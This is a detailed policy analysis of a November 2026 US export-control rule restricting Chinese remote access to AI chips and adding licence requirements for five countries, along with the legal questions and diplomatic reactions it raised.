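Section 744.24 applies regardless of the distance between linked sites, which makes it broader than the approach the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took in 2023. BIS then limited its "supercomputer" controls to machines that fit within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the volume of one or two large houses, and said that computers connected over long distances through the internet didn't count.

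Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS might count them together, and to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. This would make compliance easier to prove, but it would not reduce the total if both Chinese systems remained linked.

### Ninety days for existing services

Data centres that supplied Chinese companies with more than the limit before 19 November 2026 must have a licence, not just a pending application, by 17 February 2027, or they may "face future export restrictions". The EAR generally give the government 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, so even an operator that applied on the first day might not get an answer until the deadline.

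Under BIS's wording, the extra time is for data centres already "providing" the service. Chinese companies that hurried to reserve capacity in mid-November but had not begun using it may therefore gain nothing from signing early. A separate 30-day allowance covers some chips already in transit.

BIS can't easily switch off a server in Malaysia, so it threatens to cut off future supplies. The threat may still work, since a cloud company that can't buy the next generation of Nvidia chips will soon lose customers. BIS also says it may put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

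### Why BIS thinks remote use is dangerous

The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", the term President Trump adopted in Executive Order 14434. BIS argues that Chinese companies could use rented chips to train and run advanced models that support military and intelligence work. It cited weapons development as an example in 2023, and now adds cyber-espionage, cyberattacks, the theft of algorithms and disinformation.

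If the danger is the trained model, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is right that the chips' location matters little. A company that trains a model in Osaka can copy it to Shenzhen, just as the engineers in Malaysia could take their results home. BIS says the new rule brings the treatment of remote access closer to that of physical shipments.

Rented chips are easier to control than smuggled ones, because a host can cut off a tenant overnight, whereas no one can recall a server smuggled into Shenzhen. Tenants also leave billing records, and perhaps logs, that an investigator could examine. If the new rule pushes Chinese companies from renting chips to smuggling them, the United States will lose that control. Under case-by-case review, BIS could avoid this by licensing tenants it considers harmless and requiring operators to monitor them. It has published no decisions, so whether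 it will do this is unknown.

### Can BIS regulate a service this way?

The Export Control Reform Act lets the government control anyone's exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items under U.S. jurisdiction. Its power over other activities covers only Americans, mainly when they assist with certain weapons or foreign military intelligence. A Japanese company renting computers to a Chinese one falls outside that power, so to regulate the rental, BIS has to treat it as a transfer of the chips.

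BIS has a reasonable case, since a transfer includes a change of use within one country, and a new Chinese tenant could be such a change. BIS can also cite its 2009 opinion, which allowed restrictions on remote users to keep applying to an exported computer once a cloud provider held it. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension" of the headquarters test.

But those earlier restrictions came with a licence or a licence exception, and the exporter could refuse the terms by not shipping. The Osaka operator needed neither when it bought its H100s in 2024, so it agreed to no terms. For 15 years, BIS had also said that a company renting out capacity wasn't transmitting anything to the customer. The House passed two bills to give BIS explicit power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought BIS needed more authority, though they may only have wanted to remove doubt or to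 cover data centres in the United States.

BIS's position is therefore much stronger for chips exported after November 2026, with notice of the rule, than for chips already in place. An operator would have trouble getting a court to decide the question. The act exempts export controls from most of the usual procedures for challenging a federal regulation, and few companies that depend on Nvidia will want to sue the agency that licenses its chips.

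### The dispute over past deployments

Morrison Foerster says that, in the rule, BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of older data centres with Chinese remote users. If some of the Osaka operator's rentals to Chinese companies were already illegal before November 2026, the operator and its suppliers could face penalties, because the government has five years to bring a case. Otherwise, the operator has to worry only about rentals from then on.

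The word "for" in the rule could make a difference. BIS describes the existing headquarters test as requiring a licence to send chips "for" companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. If Nvidia sold chips to an Indonesian company and everyone knew that a Shanghai company would use them all, the sale could be "for" the Shanghai company. But BIS had not told operators that before. In 2023 it had treated the use of other people's data centres as a separate problem that the headquarters test did not solve.

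BIS has been cautious about acting on old cases, and its May 2026 guidance did not even require data centres to switch off unlicensed chips. Operators that only had Chinese tenants have a better argument than Chinese-owned operators, so it would be odd for BIS to treat them more harshly.

### Is the limit too low, or too easy to divide?

For a large cloud company, 12 million TPP, or 757 H100s, is very little. At about $25,000 each, those chips cost around $19 million, while the largest AI developers use hundreds of thousands of chips. In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS had been willing to let an ordinary buyer in a country such as Malaysia receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit. That exception did not cover Chinese-owned buyers, so the new limit doesn't contradict it, but BIS had evidently regarded such quantities as small. A Chinese carmaker that runs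 a customer-service chatbot in Europe could exceed 12 million TPP without doing anything of military interest. BIS would presumably answer that the chatbot's host can apply for a licence.

The limit is still high enough to train a capable model. DeepSeek trained V3 in about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same computing power as H100s. A tenant with 757 H100s could have done the same computing in about five months. V3 is two years old and well behind today's best models.

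A tenant could also divide its work among operators. The limit applies to one data centre or a linked group, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 750 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, for a total of 7,500. The operators might not know about one another.

Dividing the chips makes them less useful for training one large model, because the connections between sites are slow. Methods such as Google DeepMind's DiLoCo reduce this problem by having distant groups of chips work separately and combine their results only occasionally. If a tenant connected its ten clusters this way, BIS could argue that they had become linked data centres, but it would first have to discover the connection.

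Running a finished model is much easier to divide among clusters than training one, since each cluster can answer different users without exchanging data with the others. BIS says it is worried about running models as well as training them, and ten small contracts are almost as good as one large one for running them. BIS could count each customer's total across all hosts, but only if the hosts reported their Chinese tenants to a common register. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up sites. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, four weeks before the deadline for existing services.

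## Why were Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil added in November 2026?

BIS says it added the five countries because AI chips sent there are unusually likely to end up in places prohibited by US export rules. BIS gives no criteria for choosing them, and no evidence about any of them, in the summary and introduction of its November 2026 rule. The public evidence supports the choice of Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, which appear in criminal cases about smuggled chips. The choice of Indonesia makes more sense if officials were also worried about Chinese companies renting chips there, but the choice of Brazil is hard to explain.

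### What the requirement covers

Chinese-owned buyers in these countries already needed a licence under the headquarters test. Greenberg Traurig gives Singapore and Malaysia as examples of where that test applies. The new requirement mainly affects buyers with no Chinese parent, including the middlemen whom the headquarters test did not cover.

A seller now needs a US licence to export AI chips, or servers containing them, to any of the five countries. Reexports from other foreign countries and transfers within one of the five also need a licence. For example, a company in Penang needs one to sell its used H100 servers to a company in Kuala Lumpur, even though the servers stay in Malaysia. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement also covers related software and technology.

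Buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips reports the transaction. The reports are monthly, according to Stan. Companies from allied countries are not exempt, so a Japanese telecoms company can buy B200s for a data centre in Osaka without a licence but needs a licence for one in Malaysia. BIS's unissued draft of July 2025, which covered only Malaysia and Thailand, would have given companies from some friendly countries the same temporary relief as American ones.

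BIS says it will decide case by case on applications under section 744.24, the new check on data centres with Chinese customers, but its summary doesn't state a review policy for the five countries. However, it put them in the part of the regulations that covers groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and in 2023 it presumed approval for most buyers in D:1 and D:4 countries. If BIS follows the same policy here, a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent should usually get its chips, though later than before.

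### Two buyers in Johor

Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, has become one of South-East Asia's main data-centre hubs. Suppose two companies there each order 1,000 B200 chips, or 125 eight-chip servers. One is the local subsidiary of an American cloud company, and the other is owned by a Malaysian family and has only Malaysian customers.

| Transaction | American-owned company | Malaysian-owned company |
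|---|---|---|
| Buying the chips in October 2026 | No licence | No licence |
| Buying them in December 2026 | No licence, but monthly reports | Licence |
| Reselling ten servers to a Malaysian bank | Licence | Licence |
| Renting 300 B200s to a Chinese company | No licence | No separate licence, but the original one may forbid it |
| Renting 500 B200s to a Chinese company | Licence | Licence |

The Malaysian company needs a licence even though it has no Chinese customers, while the American one can rent out up to 333 B200s to Chinese companies without one. BIS evidently trusts American owners more. It has some reason to, because it can fine an American parent company or prosecute its managers in the United States.

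But a company headquartered in the United States may still smuggle chips. Hao Global, which pleaded guilty to smuggling, was based in Texas, and Janford Realtor, which prosecutors call a front for smuggling chips through Malaysia and Thailand, was based in Florida. A company like that could open an office in Johor and claim the exemption, though its supplier would have to report the sales every month, which would give investigators a list of servers to look for.

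Ownership can also be hard to establish. AirTrunk, a data-centre company with a site in Johor, has its headquarters in Sydney, but funds managed by the American investment firm Blackstone own most of it. BIS would have to decide whether Blackstone is its ultimate parent. The answer may not matter much, because companies like AirTrunk usually provide the building and power while their tenants bring their own servers. If the tenant is Microsoft, for example, the chips go to an American company regardless of who owns the building.

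The exemption is less clear when an American customer rents the servers as well as the space. According to Morrison Foerster, it covers American "ultimate consignees or end users". If the Malaysian company buys the 1,000 chips and rents all of them to an American software company, the software company is the end user in the everyday sense. But BIS has long held that a customer who rents computing power doesn't receive the hardware, so a cautious seller would apply for a licence.

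Even if BIS approves most applications, local operators will have to wait for chips that their American competitors can order at once. Shortly before the rule came out, Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, told Bloomberg that he expected the tighter controls to reduce demand for AI computing in the region's data centres, with Malaysia hit hardest (cited in 박, 2026, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*).

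### "Higher-than-normal" and "unacceptable" risk

In its summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security says the five countries have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". A few pages later, it says they present an "unacceptable risk of diversion". It does not define either phrase there.

To show that a country's risk of diversion is higher than normal, BIS would need to compare it with the normal risk, but it would have to decide how much diversion it can accept before it could show that the risk is unacceptable. Thailand, for example, could be riskier than Norway and still be safe enough for sales without a licence.

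BIS also does not explain there whether it was thinking of the number of chips that go missing or the share. If one country imports 100,000 chips and 2% disappear, 2,000 are missing. If another imports 1,000 and half disappear, only 500 are. A shipment to the second country is much riskier, but the first country is a bigger problem for the United States. Malaysia might qualify because its imports are so large, even if nearly all its buyers are honest. That reasoning would be harder to apply to Brazil, which has far fewer AI chips.

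The exemption for American buyers suggests that BIS thinks the risk lies mainly with the buyers, because weak customs checks at a port would be a problem whoever owned the servers.

### Smuggling or renting?

News organisations disagreed about the purpose of the five-country requirement. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026), a Reuters report, says the requirement is meant to reduce illegal diversion. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), says it is meant to stop Chinese customers from remotely using data centres in those countries.

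Reuters is closer to BIS's wording, because legal renting is not diversion. BIS also dealt with renting separately in section 744.24, which is not limited to the five countries.

But requiring a licence for the destination would help BIS enforce section 744.24, which doesn't require a licence from a seller whose customer has deceived it about the tenants. A seller exporting to Malaysia now has to apply for a licence even if it suspects nothing, unless the buyer is American-owned, and BIS can ask who the tenants will be before the chips leave.

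This would explain why BIS added Indonesia, where the public evidence concerns a Shanghai company renting chips in Jakarta. The New York Times's count of data centres with Chinese part-owners or customers also covered exactly the four South-East Asian countries that BIS named. But BIS did not add Japan, where Tencent's reported deal near Osaka was more than six times as large as the one in Jakarta.

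The July 2025 draft fits this explanation too, because BIS aimed it at smuggling and left Indonesia out. The report about Jakarta appeared a few months later. BIS may have added Indonesia because of that report, though it hasn't said so.

### The places BIS did not name

Some of the omissions are easy to explain. Vietnam and most of the Gulf states already needed a licence because of their Country Groups, and the UAE has its own arrangement. These four had no such requirement and still have none:

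| Place | Country Group | Public evidence of a route to China |
|---|---|---|
| India | A:5 | A few small shipments of Nvidia chips in trade records |
| Japan | A:5 | Tencent's reported use of about 15,000 chips near Osaka, which was legal |
| Taiwan | A:6 | Chips made there for Huawei through an intermediary |
| Türkiye | A:5 | Little about AI chips; the known cases mostly concern goods for Russia |

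The evidence against India is slight, but stronger than any public evidence against Brazil. Türkiye has a record of diversion, but mostly of ordinary electronics and machine parts going to Russia. It might be included under a general standard of diversion risk, but not under one limited to AI chips going to China.

Country Groups explain part of the pattern, because A:5 contains the closest partners of the United States. But Singapore is in A:6, like Taiwan, and BIS had to override its own grouping to add it. This suggests that BIS took the evidence there seriously.

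Membership of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the export-control pact, fits better. India, Japan and Türkiye belong to it, but none of the five added countries does. Members agree to control a common list of sensitive goods, so BIS might expect more help from them. Taiwan is outside too, but it can't easily join because few governments recognise it as a state, and it has put Huawei on its own list of restricted buyers. But BIS does not cite membership as a reason, and it left out many other non-members, such as the Philippines and Chile.

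Taiwan's commercial importance may also have played a part. Its factories make most of the world's AI chips and many of the servers. A licence requirement for Taiwan could have delayed deliveries to American companies, which get much of their hardware there.

Public evidence is also a poor way to compare smuggling across countries, because it depends on how much each government investigates. Much of what is known about Singapore and Malaysia comes from their own police, prosecutors and customs officers. A government that didn't inspect server shipments would have no seizures to report. BIS may have intelligence about countries with fewer public cases, but an outsider without it can't tell whether Indonesia has little smuggling or little enforcement.

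An earlier press report had spoken of seven countries. In its summary, BIS doesn't mention any that it considered and left out.

### Why Brazil?

Brazil is far from the known smuggling routes and does not appear in the criminal cases or in the shipments that C4ADS traced. Its government also has long experience with export controls through the Missile Technology Control Regime.

One possible reason for adding Brazil is TikTok's data-centre project in Ceará, in the north-east of the country. In December 2025 TikTok, then owned by China's ByteDance, announced that it would invest more than 200 billion reais (about $38 billion) in the project. Its partners include Omnia, a Brazilian data-centre company. If ByteDance bought restricted chips for the site, the seller would already need a licence under the headquarters test. But if a Brazilian partner bought the chips and rented them to ByteDance,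 the seller would not have needed a licence before November 2026.

That would justify watching one large project, but it would not show that Brazilian companies smuggle chips. TikTok might also use the servers mainly to recommend videos, and BIS exempted recommendation systems from section 744.24. That exemption does not apply to the five-country requirement, so a Brazilian operator would still need a licence to buy the chips.

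BIS could also have added Brazil in anticipation of smuggling. Brazil has cheap renewable electricity, and in 2025 its government announced tax breaks for data centres, so imports of AI chips were likely to grow. If smugglers left South-East Asia, they might look for another large market where a big order would not stand out. But this argument would apply equally to India, which is building more data centres than Brazil.

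Another possibility is that BIS added Brazil for political reasons. President Trump put a 50% tariff on many Brazilian goods in 2025, partly because of the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro. No public evidence connects that dispute to the chip rule, but BIS invites suspicion by naming Brazil without giving a reason.

### Who wrote the rule

In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the President. An agency rarely announces that others wrote its regulation. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

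The Treasury's role is especially unusual. The Treasury runs American financial sanctions and reviews foreign investment, but the Departments of State, Defense and Energy normally help BIS decide on export licences.

Work on restricting remote access had begun by August 2026, when The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* reported that a small group in the government was preparing a rule. Around 12 November, two people familiar with the process told The Information that the Commerce Department was finishing it, according to *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*. The article suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

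By then the Commerce Department had many critics. Jensen Huang had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his ties to Alice Huang, formerly of Megaspeed, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly accused Commerce of delay. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) quotes former Commerce officials who describe "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Secretary Howard Lutnick and allege that the department failed to act on evidence of smuggling. Their comments were about how the department was run and did not address who wrote the rule.

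President Trump acknowledged the tension between the two departments on 16 November. ABC News reports that he suggested Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. He left for Asia that day and was due to meet President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect.

Who wrote the rule probably doesn't affect its legal force, because BIS issued it under its own authority. It could matter in practice, because BIS staff now have to decide applications under a text that other people wrote and answer exporters' questions about it. The rule also contains two different standards of risk, possibly because several people wrote it in a hurry.

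BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act to issue the 132-page rule without first asking for comments (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). This gave buyers in the five countries less time to stockpile chips, which was also BIS's reason for not giving notice in 2022. But it also meant BIS did not have to defend its choice of countries before the requirement began. The public can comment on the rule, including on why Brazil was added, until 19 January 2027.

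### The power to add more countries

The Secretary of Commerce can extend the requirement to other countries only after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. BIS does not say in its summary that the person consulted has to agree.

The summary describes any country added this way as having a "higher-than-normal" risk of diversion, a phrase so vague that it would do little to limit which countries are chosen. The decision belongs to Lutnick, whom Bessent had just accused of delay. The Defense and Energy departments have no stated role, and neither does the Treasury, even though it helped write the rule.

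BIS could already add a country by issuing another rule, and it has just added five at once with immediate effect. The new power may still save weeks of drafting and argument between departments. If Malaysian smugglers started ordering through Manila, for example, the Secretary could add the Philippines before many shipments had left.

BIS's ability to add countries quickly creates uncertainty for honest buyers. A Philippine company planning a data centre for 2028 can't be sure it will still be able to buy chips without a licence. An American-owned competitor has less to fear if BIS extends the same exemption to any country it adds, but BIS's summary mentions the exemption only for "these five countries".

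### Checks on chip factories

A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's chips may try to have its own design made abroad. It can set up or hire a company in another country to order the chips without telling the factory who will get them. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that Huawei had used shell companies to get more than 2 million AI processor dies from TSMC in Taiwan. That is far more than the number of Nvidia chips in all known smuggling cases.

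In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced a presumption that helps to catch such orders: factories treat advanced logic chips as 3A090.a items. The presumption doesn't apply to "approved" or "authorized" designers, such as Nvidia and Apple. For other designers, the factory or packager has to show that the chip isn't a 3A090.a item, for example because it has far fewer transistors than the H100, which has 80 billion.

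The November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to do this for designers from places where AI chips need a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, the options depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. BIS says it wants to oversee companies from certain countries when they use advanced factories elsewhere.

BIS therefore also made business harder for chip designers in the five countries when it added them to the licence requirement, even for designers that had never bought an Nvidia chip. For example, if a start-up in Singapore designs a processor for security cameras and has it made in Taiwan, the factory may now have to presume that the processor is an AI chip, and it would then need a licence to deliver it to Singapore. Before November, the same presumption would have mattered less, because BIS was not enforcing any licence requirement for most buyers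 in Singapore.

Singapore is a plausible place for this kind of evasion. In January 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that TSMC had stopped working with PowerAIR, a Singapore company, after a review raised concerns about American export controls. The start-up could avoid the problem by getting BIS to approve it as a designer, but that would be a greater burden for a company with 20 employees than for one like Apple.

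### Penalties for countries that tolerate evasion

BIS also says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion of the rule. It may respond in several ways:

- restricting imports from the country
- requiring licences for more exports of advanced chips
- downgrading the country in the American export-control system
- putting foreign companies or people involved on the Entity List, or temporarily banning exports to them

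A downgrade would affect much more than AI chips. Singapore could be removed from Country Group A:6 and lose some licence exceptions for other goods. If BIS moved Malaysia into a Country Group D category, American companies might need licences to send it products unrelated to data centres.

Import restrictions would be a harsher penalty for countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, which sell many electronics to the United States. The Export Control Reform Act covers exports, so the administration would probably have to use another law. One option is section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets the President restrict imports that threaten national security. BIS carries out the investigations under that section.

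BIS does not explain in its summary what counts as tolerating evasion. Ignoring repeated American warnings about a known smuggler presumably would count. But Singapore has no general duty to enforce American export rules, and it charged the men in its main case with fraud instead. If BIS treated every smuggled server as a sign of tolerance, governments would have a reason to stop looking for them.

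## What diplomatic friction have the choices caused?

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 angered some American allies by ranking them below others. China, whose companies rent computing power in the countries named in the November 2026 rule, protested that rule most strongly. Malaysia and Singapore have mostly complied or asked for better terms. China threatened countermeasures but seems to have taken none against the rule by early December, and it extended a trade concession a week after the threat.

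### Europe and India in 2025

The European Commission protested on the day BIS announced the Diffusion Rule. Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioners for technology and trade, said the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Seventeen of the 27 member states were outside the rule's top tier and faced import limits. The Commission conducts trade policy for all 27, so it had reason to object even if few of the 17 would have reached their limits soon.

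Poland's digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said his government would try to change the US decision to limit Poland's supply of AI chips. Swiss officials also raised their country's limits with Washington. Both countries had ordered F-35s, and it was odd for the United States to sell them its most advanced fighter jet while limiting their supply of chips.

The practical losses varied a lot. The table compares computing projects of the time with the 790 million in total processing performance (TPP) that each country would have been allocated through 2027. It counts the chips at Switzerland's Alps and Poland's Helios as H100s and the GB300 as a B200.

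| Country | Project | AI chips | Share of the country's allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Helios, a research supercomputer in Kraków | 440 | Under 1% |
| Switzerland | Alps, the national supercomputer in Lugano | 10,752 | 22% |
| India | First H100s and H200s for a government AI programme | About 14,400 | 29% |
| Portugal | Data centre in Sines for Microsoft | About 12,600 GB300s | 57% |

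Alps and Helios were already running, so the rule would have affected only their successors. A Polish university could have bought another Helios under the exception for small orders. For Poland, the greater risk was to commercial projects and to the public sites that the Commission proposed in February 2025, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. One such site filled with B200s would have used more than four times Poland's allocation unless its operator had obtained special status from BIS.

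The Portuguese operator could also have sought special status, but it would then have needed an American agency's permission to build in Portugal, which would have been awkward to explain to investors.

Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that Reliance, India's largest private company, was planning a data centre there of up to 3 gigawatts. At the ratio of power to chips in Humain's plans, it would hold almost a million chips. The rule would have let a company with national status install the equivalent of about 140,000 B200s in India by 2027. Reliance was unlikely to fill the site by then, but the rule did not specify limits for later years, so Reliance could not plan around them.

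India and the EU both bargained. In February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi and President Trump agreed to work on a plan for building large American-made AI systems in India. In a joint statement that August, after the Trump administration had said it would drop the rule, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and would align its security requirements with American ones to stop the technology from leaking.

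The protests probably helped end the rule. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would stop enforcing it, the agency said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". American companies were also lobbying against the rule, so the governments' protests were not the only pressure. The November 2026 rule named no European country and left India out.

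### Malaysia's permits and promises

The United States pressed Malaysia about chips long before it required a licence to export them there. In March 2025 Tengku Zafrul Aziz, then Malaysia's trade minister, told the Financial Times that American officials wanted the country to monitor every arriving shipment of Nvidia chips.

On 14 July Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone sending high-performance American AI chips out of the country would need a permit, even if the chips were only passing through. Exporters must notify the government at least 30 days in advance. The requirement could take effect at once because the ministry relied on a catch-all power in the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which covers goods that aren't on Malaysia's control list.

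Malaysia was complying with an American request, but it was probably also bargaining. Ten days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that the Commerce Department was drafting restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand, and on 7 July Trump had announced a 25% tariff on Malaysian goods.

The permit rule applies when chips leave the country. It gives customs officers a reason to stop a mislabelled shipment, as they did twice in 2026, but the government doesn't learn from it who bought the chips in Malaysia or who is renting them.

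In October 2025, Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed a trade agreement in Kuala Lumpur. Malaysia agreed to align with American export controls, including those that no other country has adopted, and to stop its companies from undermining them. The agreement kept the American tariff on most Malaysian goods at 19%. A month later, China told Malaysia that it had "grave concerns" about parts of the agreement.

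In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind the tariffs did not authorise them, so Malaysia lost part of what it had bargained for. It is unclear how far Malaysia still feels bound by the deal.

Some American politicians wanted to help Malaysia enforce the controls. Four days after the signing, Senator Tom Cotton proposed several kinds of support in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, published by his office. These included advising Malaysian officials on how to identify the real owners of new data-centre companies, and speeding up customs clearance for chips with built-in protection against diversion.

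On 12 November 2026, three days before BIS released its rule, Malaysia said it was also considering a law to oversee data centres and their use of powerful chips, according to 박, citing Reuters. Such a law could give officials information about buyers and tenants that the permit rule doesn't provide, but the government had not committed to one.

### Malaysia's response to the licence requirement

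The Malaysian government almost immediately told its data centres to obey the American rule. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) carries a Reuters interview of 18 November in which the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, called the chips strategic assets and said the rule would give investors "clear direction". He said Malaysia would inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once it understood the requirements, and would ask American officials about licensing and services to third parties.

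Johari was less accommodating about the accusation behind the rule. He said Malaysia had received no evidence that data-centre tenants had re-exported chips in breach of American rules, and that the United States would have to name the companies and produce their shipping documents. A day later, however, a deputy minister told parliament that the government would work with customs to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

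By 1 December Johari wanted the United States to provide a list of companies importing Nvidia AI chips. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) quotes him asking how Malaysia could enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". The United States had put Megaspeed and six related companies on a trade blacklist in November. Malaysia had substantially complied by applying the blacklist inside its own borders, ordering its data centres not to host the companies, lease capacity to them or do other business with them.

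His request is reasonable. Sellers now have to report shipments to American-owned buyers in Malaysia and apply for a licence to ship to most others, so BIS will soon know who is importing the chips. It could share some of that information with Malaysia, although licence records are normally confidential. But the new paperwork won't identify everyone who bought chips before November, and Malaysia is being asked to account for those chips.

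Anwar spoke to parliament the same day. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he had discussed the matter with Trump at the ASEAN summit in Manila, and with the Secretary of State and the US Trade Representative. He was ready to accept a condition that chips American companies produced in Malaysia could be exported only to the United States. He would not accept a ban on Chinese or other foreign companies investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets.

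The position is confusing because BIS describes its rule differently. The new requirement covers AI chips entering Malaysia or moving within it, and BIS's summary doesn't mention sending all locally produced chips to America. The rule also doesn't ban Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia. Anwar may have been describing demands from the wider trade negotiations, or confusing them with the chip rule. Either way, the November rule did not require what he most firmly refused.

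He told parliament that Malaysia would accept the American condition because "we have no other choice" if it wanted to develop its semiconductor and electronics industries.

### Singapore's line on foreign export controls

Singapore cooperates with American investigators but has not promised to adopt American export controls. Its Strategic Goods (Control) Act mainly follows lists that governments have agreed on through international export-control regimes, and those lists don't include the American thresholds for AI chips. That is why prosecutors in Singapore's main server case brought fraud charges.

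Prime Minister Lawrence Wong repeated this position on 17 November and promised "clear and firm" action against companies that use Singapore to get around other countries' controls (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). He also offered to arrange American checks on how companies in Singapore use their chips, as the government had done at Megaspeed in June 2025.

The customs service has contributed mainly by investigating. In February 2025, it and the police opened an inquiry into whether several companies had made false declarations when buying servers. The inquiry also covered Megaspeed and Alice Huang. Tham writes that Huang received a stern warning and was banned from re-entering the country because police found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information.

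Singapore's home affairs ministry has complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, particularly in a case involving Super Micro, according to Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*. The Justice Department may have wanted to protect its own case against Super Micro employees, but the complaint makes it harder for Washington to blame the remaining gaps entirely on Singapore.

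The Singapore government's public response to the new requirement was mild. In a statement on 16 November, it defended the country as "a trusted international business hub" (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Two ministries said they were consulting companies and looking for ways to keep "trusted access" to the technology (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers*). The digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, on 17 November, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements.

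Singapore may want something like the UAE's list of approved buyers. American AI companies with offices there, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, don't need such a list because American-owned buyers are exempt. The exemption doesn't cover Singaporean universities or Singtel, the national telecoms company, which rents out Nvidia chips.

Wong expected the rule to reduce the flow of chips through Singapore but thought the country could manage. According to Tham, Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 but used only 1% of its chips. A licence depends on where the chips go, so the rule shouldn't affect chips billed to Singapore but shipped to Texas.

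### Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

The governments of Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil seem to have said much less in public. That doesn't mean they agree with the rule.

Thailand and Indonesia had already agreed to cooperate on export controls in joint statements with the United States in 2025, as part of their tariff talks. A public refusal to cooperate on chips could put those talks at risk. Both also want American cloud companies to keep building there, and the rule makes that easier than building with local companies.

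Brazil has more reason to complain, given the lack of public evidence against it, and it has clashed openly with the Trump administration before. But it has fewer AI data centres than Malaysia, so the requirement affects fewer projects there for now. The Brazilian government can still object formally during the comment period.

### China's objections

Two Chinese ministries condemned the rule on 17 November. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". Long-arm jurisdiction means applying one country's law to people in another. The commerce ministry objected that the United States had interfered in normal trade between Chinese companies and foreign ones, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*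 (2026). Both outlets belong to the Chinese state or Communist Party, so they are good sources for the official position.

The objection is partly fair. If a Malaysian company rents servers in Johor to a company from Shenzhen, neither party is American, and the United States claims authority over the deal only because of the chips. But China has used the same kind of power. In October 2025 its commerce ministry announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export some goods containing even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. It suspended the rule a few weeks later as part of a truce with Washington.

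The commerce ministry also said the United States had departed from an "important consensus" between the two presidents, but did not say which commitment the rule had broken.

### A threat followed by a concession

China's commerce ministry asked for talks and said it would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on going its own way, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*. BIS put the rule into force two days later, which on a literal reading met China's condition for countermeasures.

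Then, on 24 November, China prolonged a concession. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items* (2026) reports that, until 27 January 2027, China would keep suspending its near-total ban on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, along with stricter checks on graphite.

China had imposed the ban in December 2024, one day after the United States tightened its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. China produces almost all of the world's newly refined gallium, which manufacturers use in radar and power electronics. The ministry could retaliate in the same way again just by letting the suspension expire on 27 November.

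Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute attached to the commerce ministry, called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The extension lasts two months, compared with a year for the first suspension, so China can use the ban as a threat again in January. A separate ban on dual-use exports to American military users stayed in place throughout.

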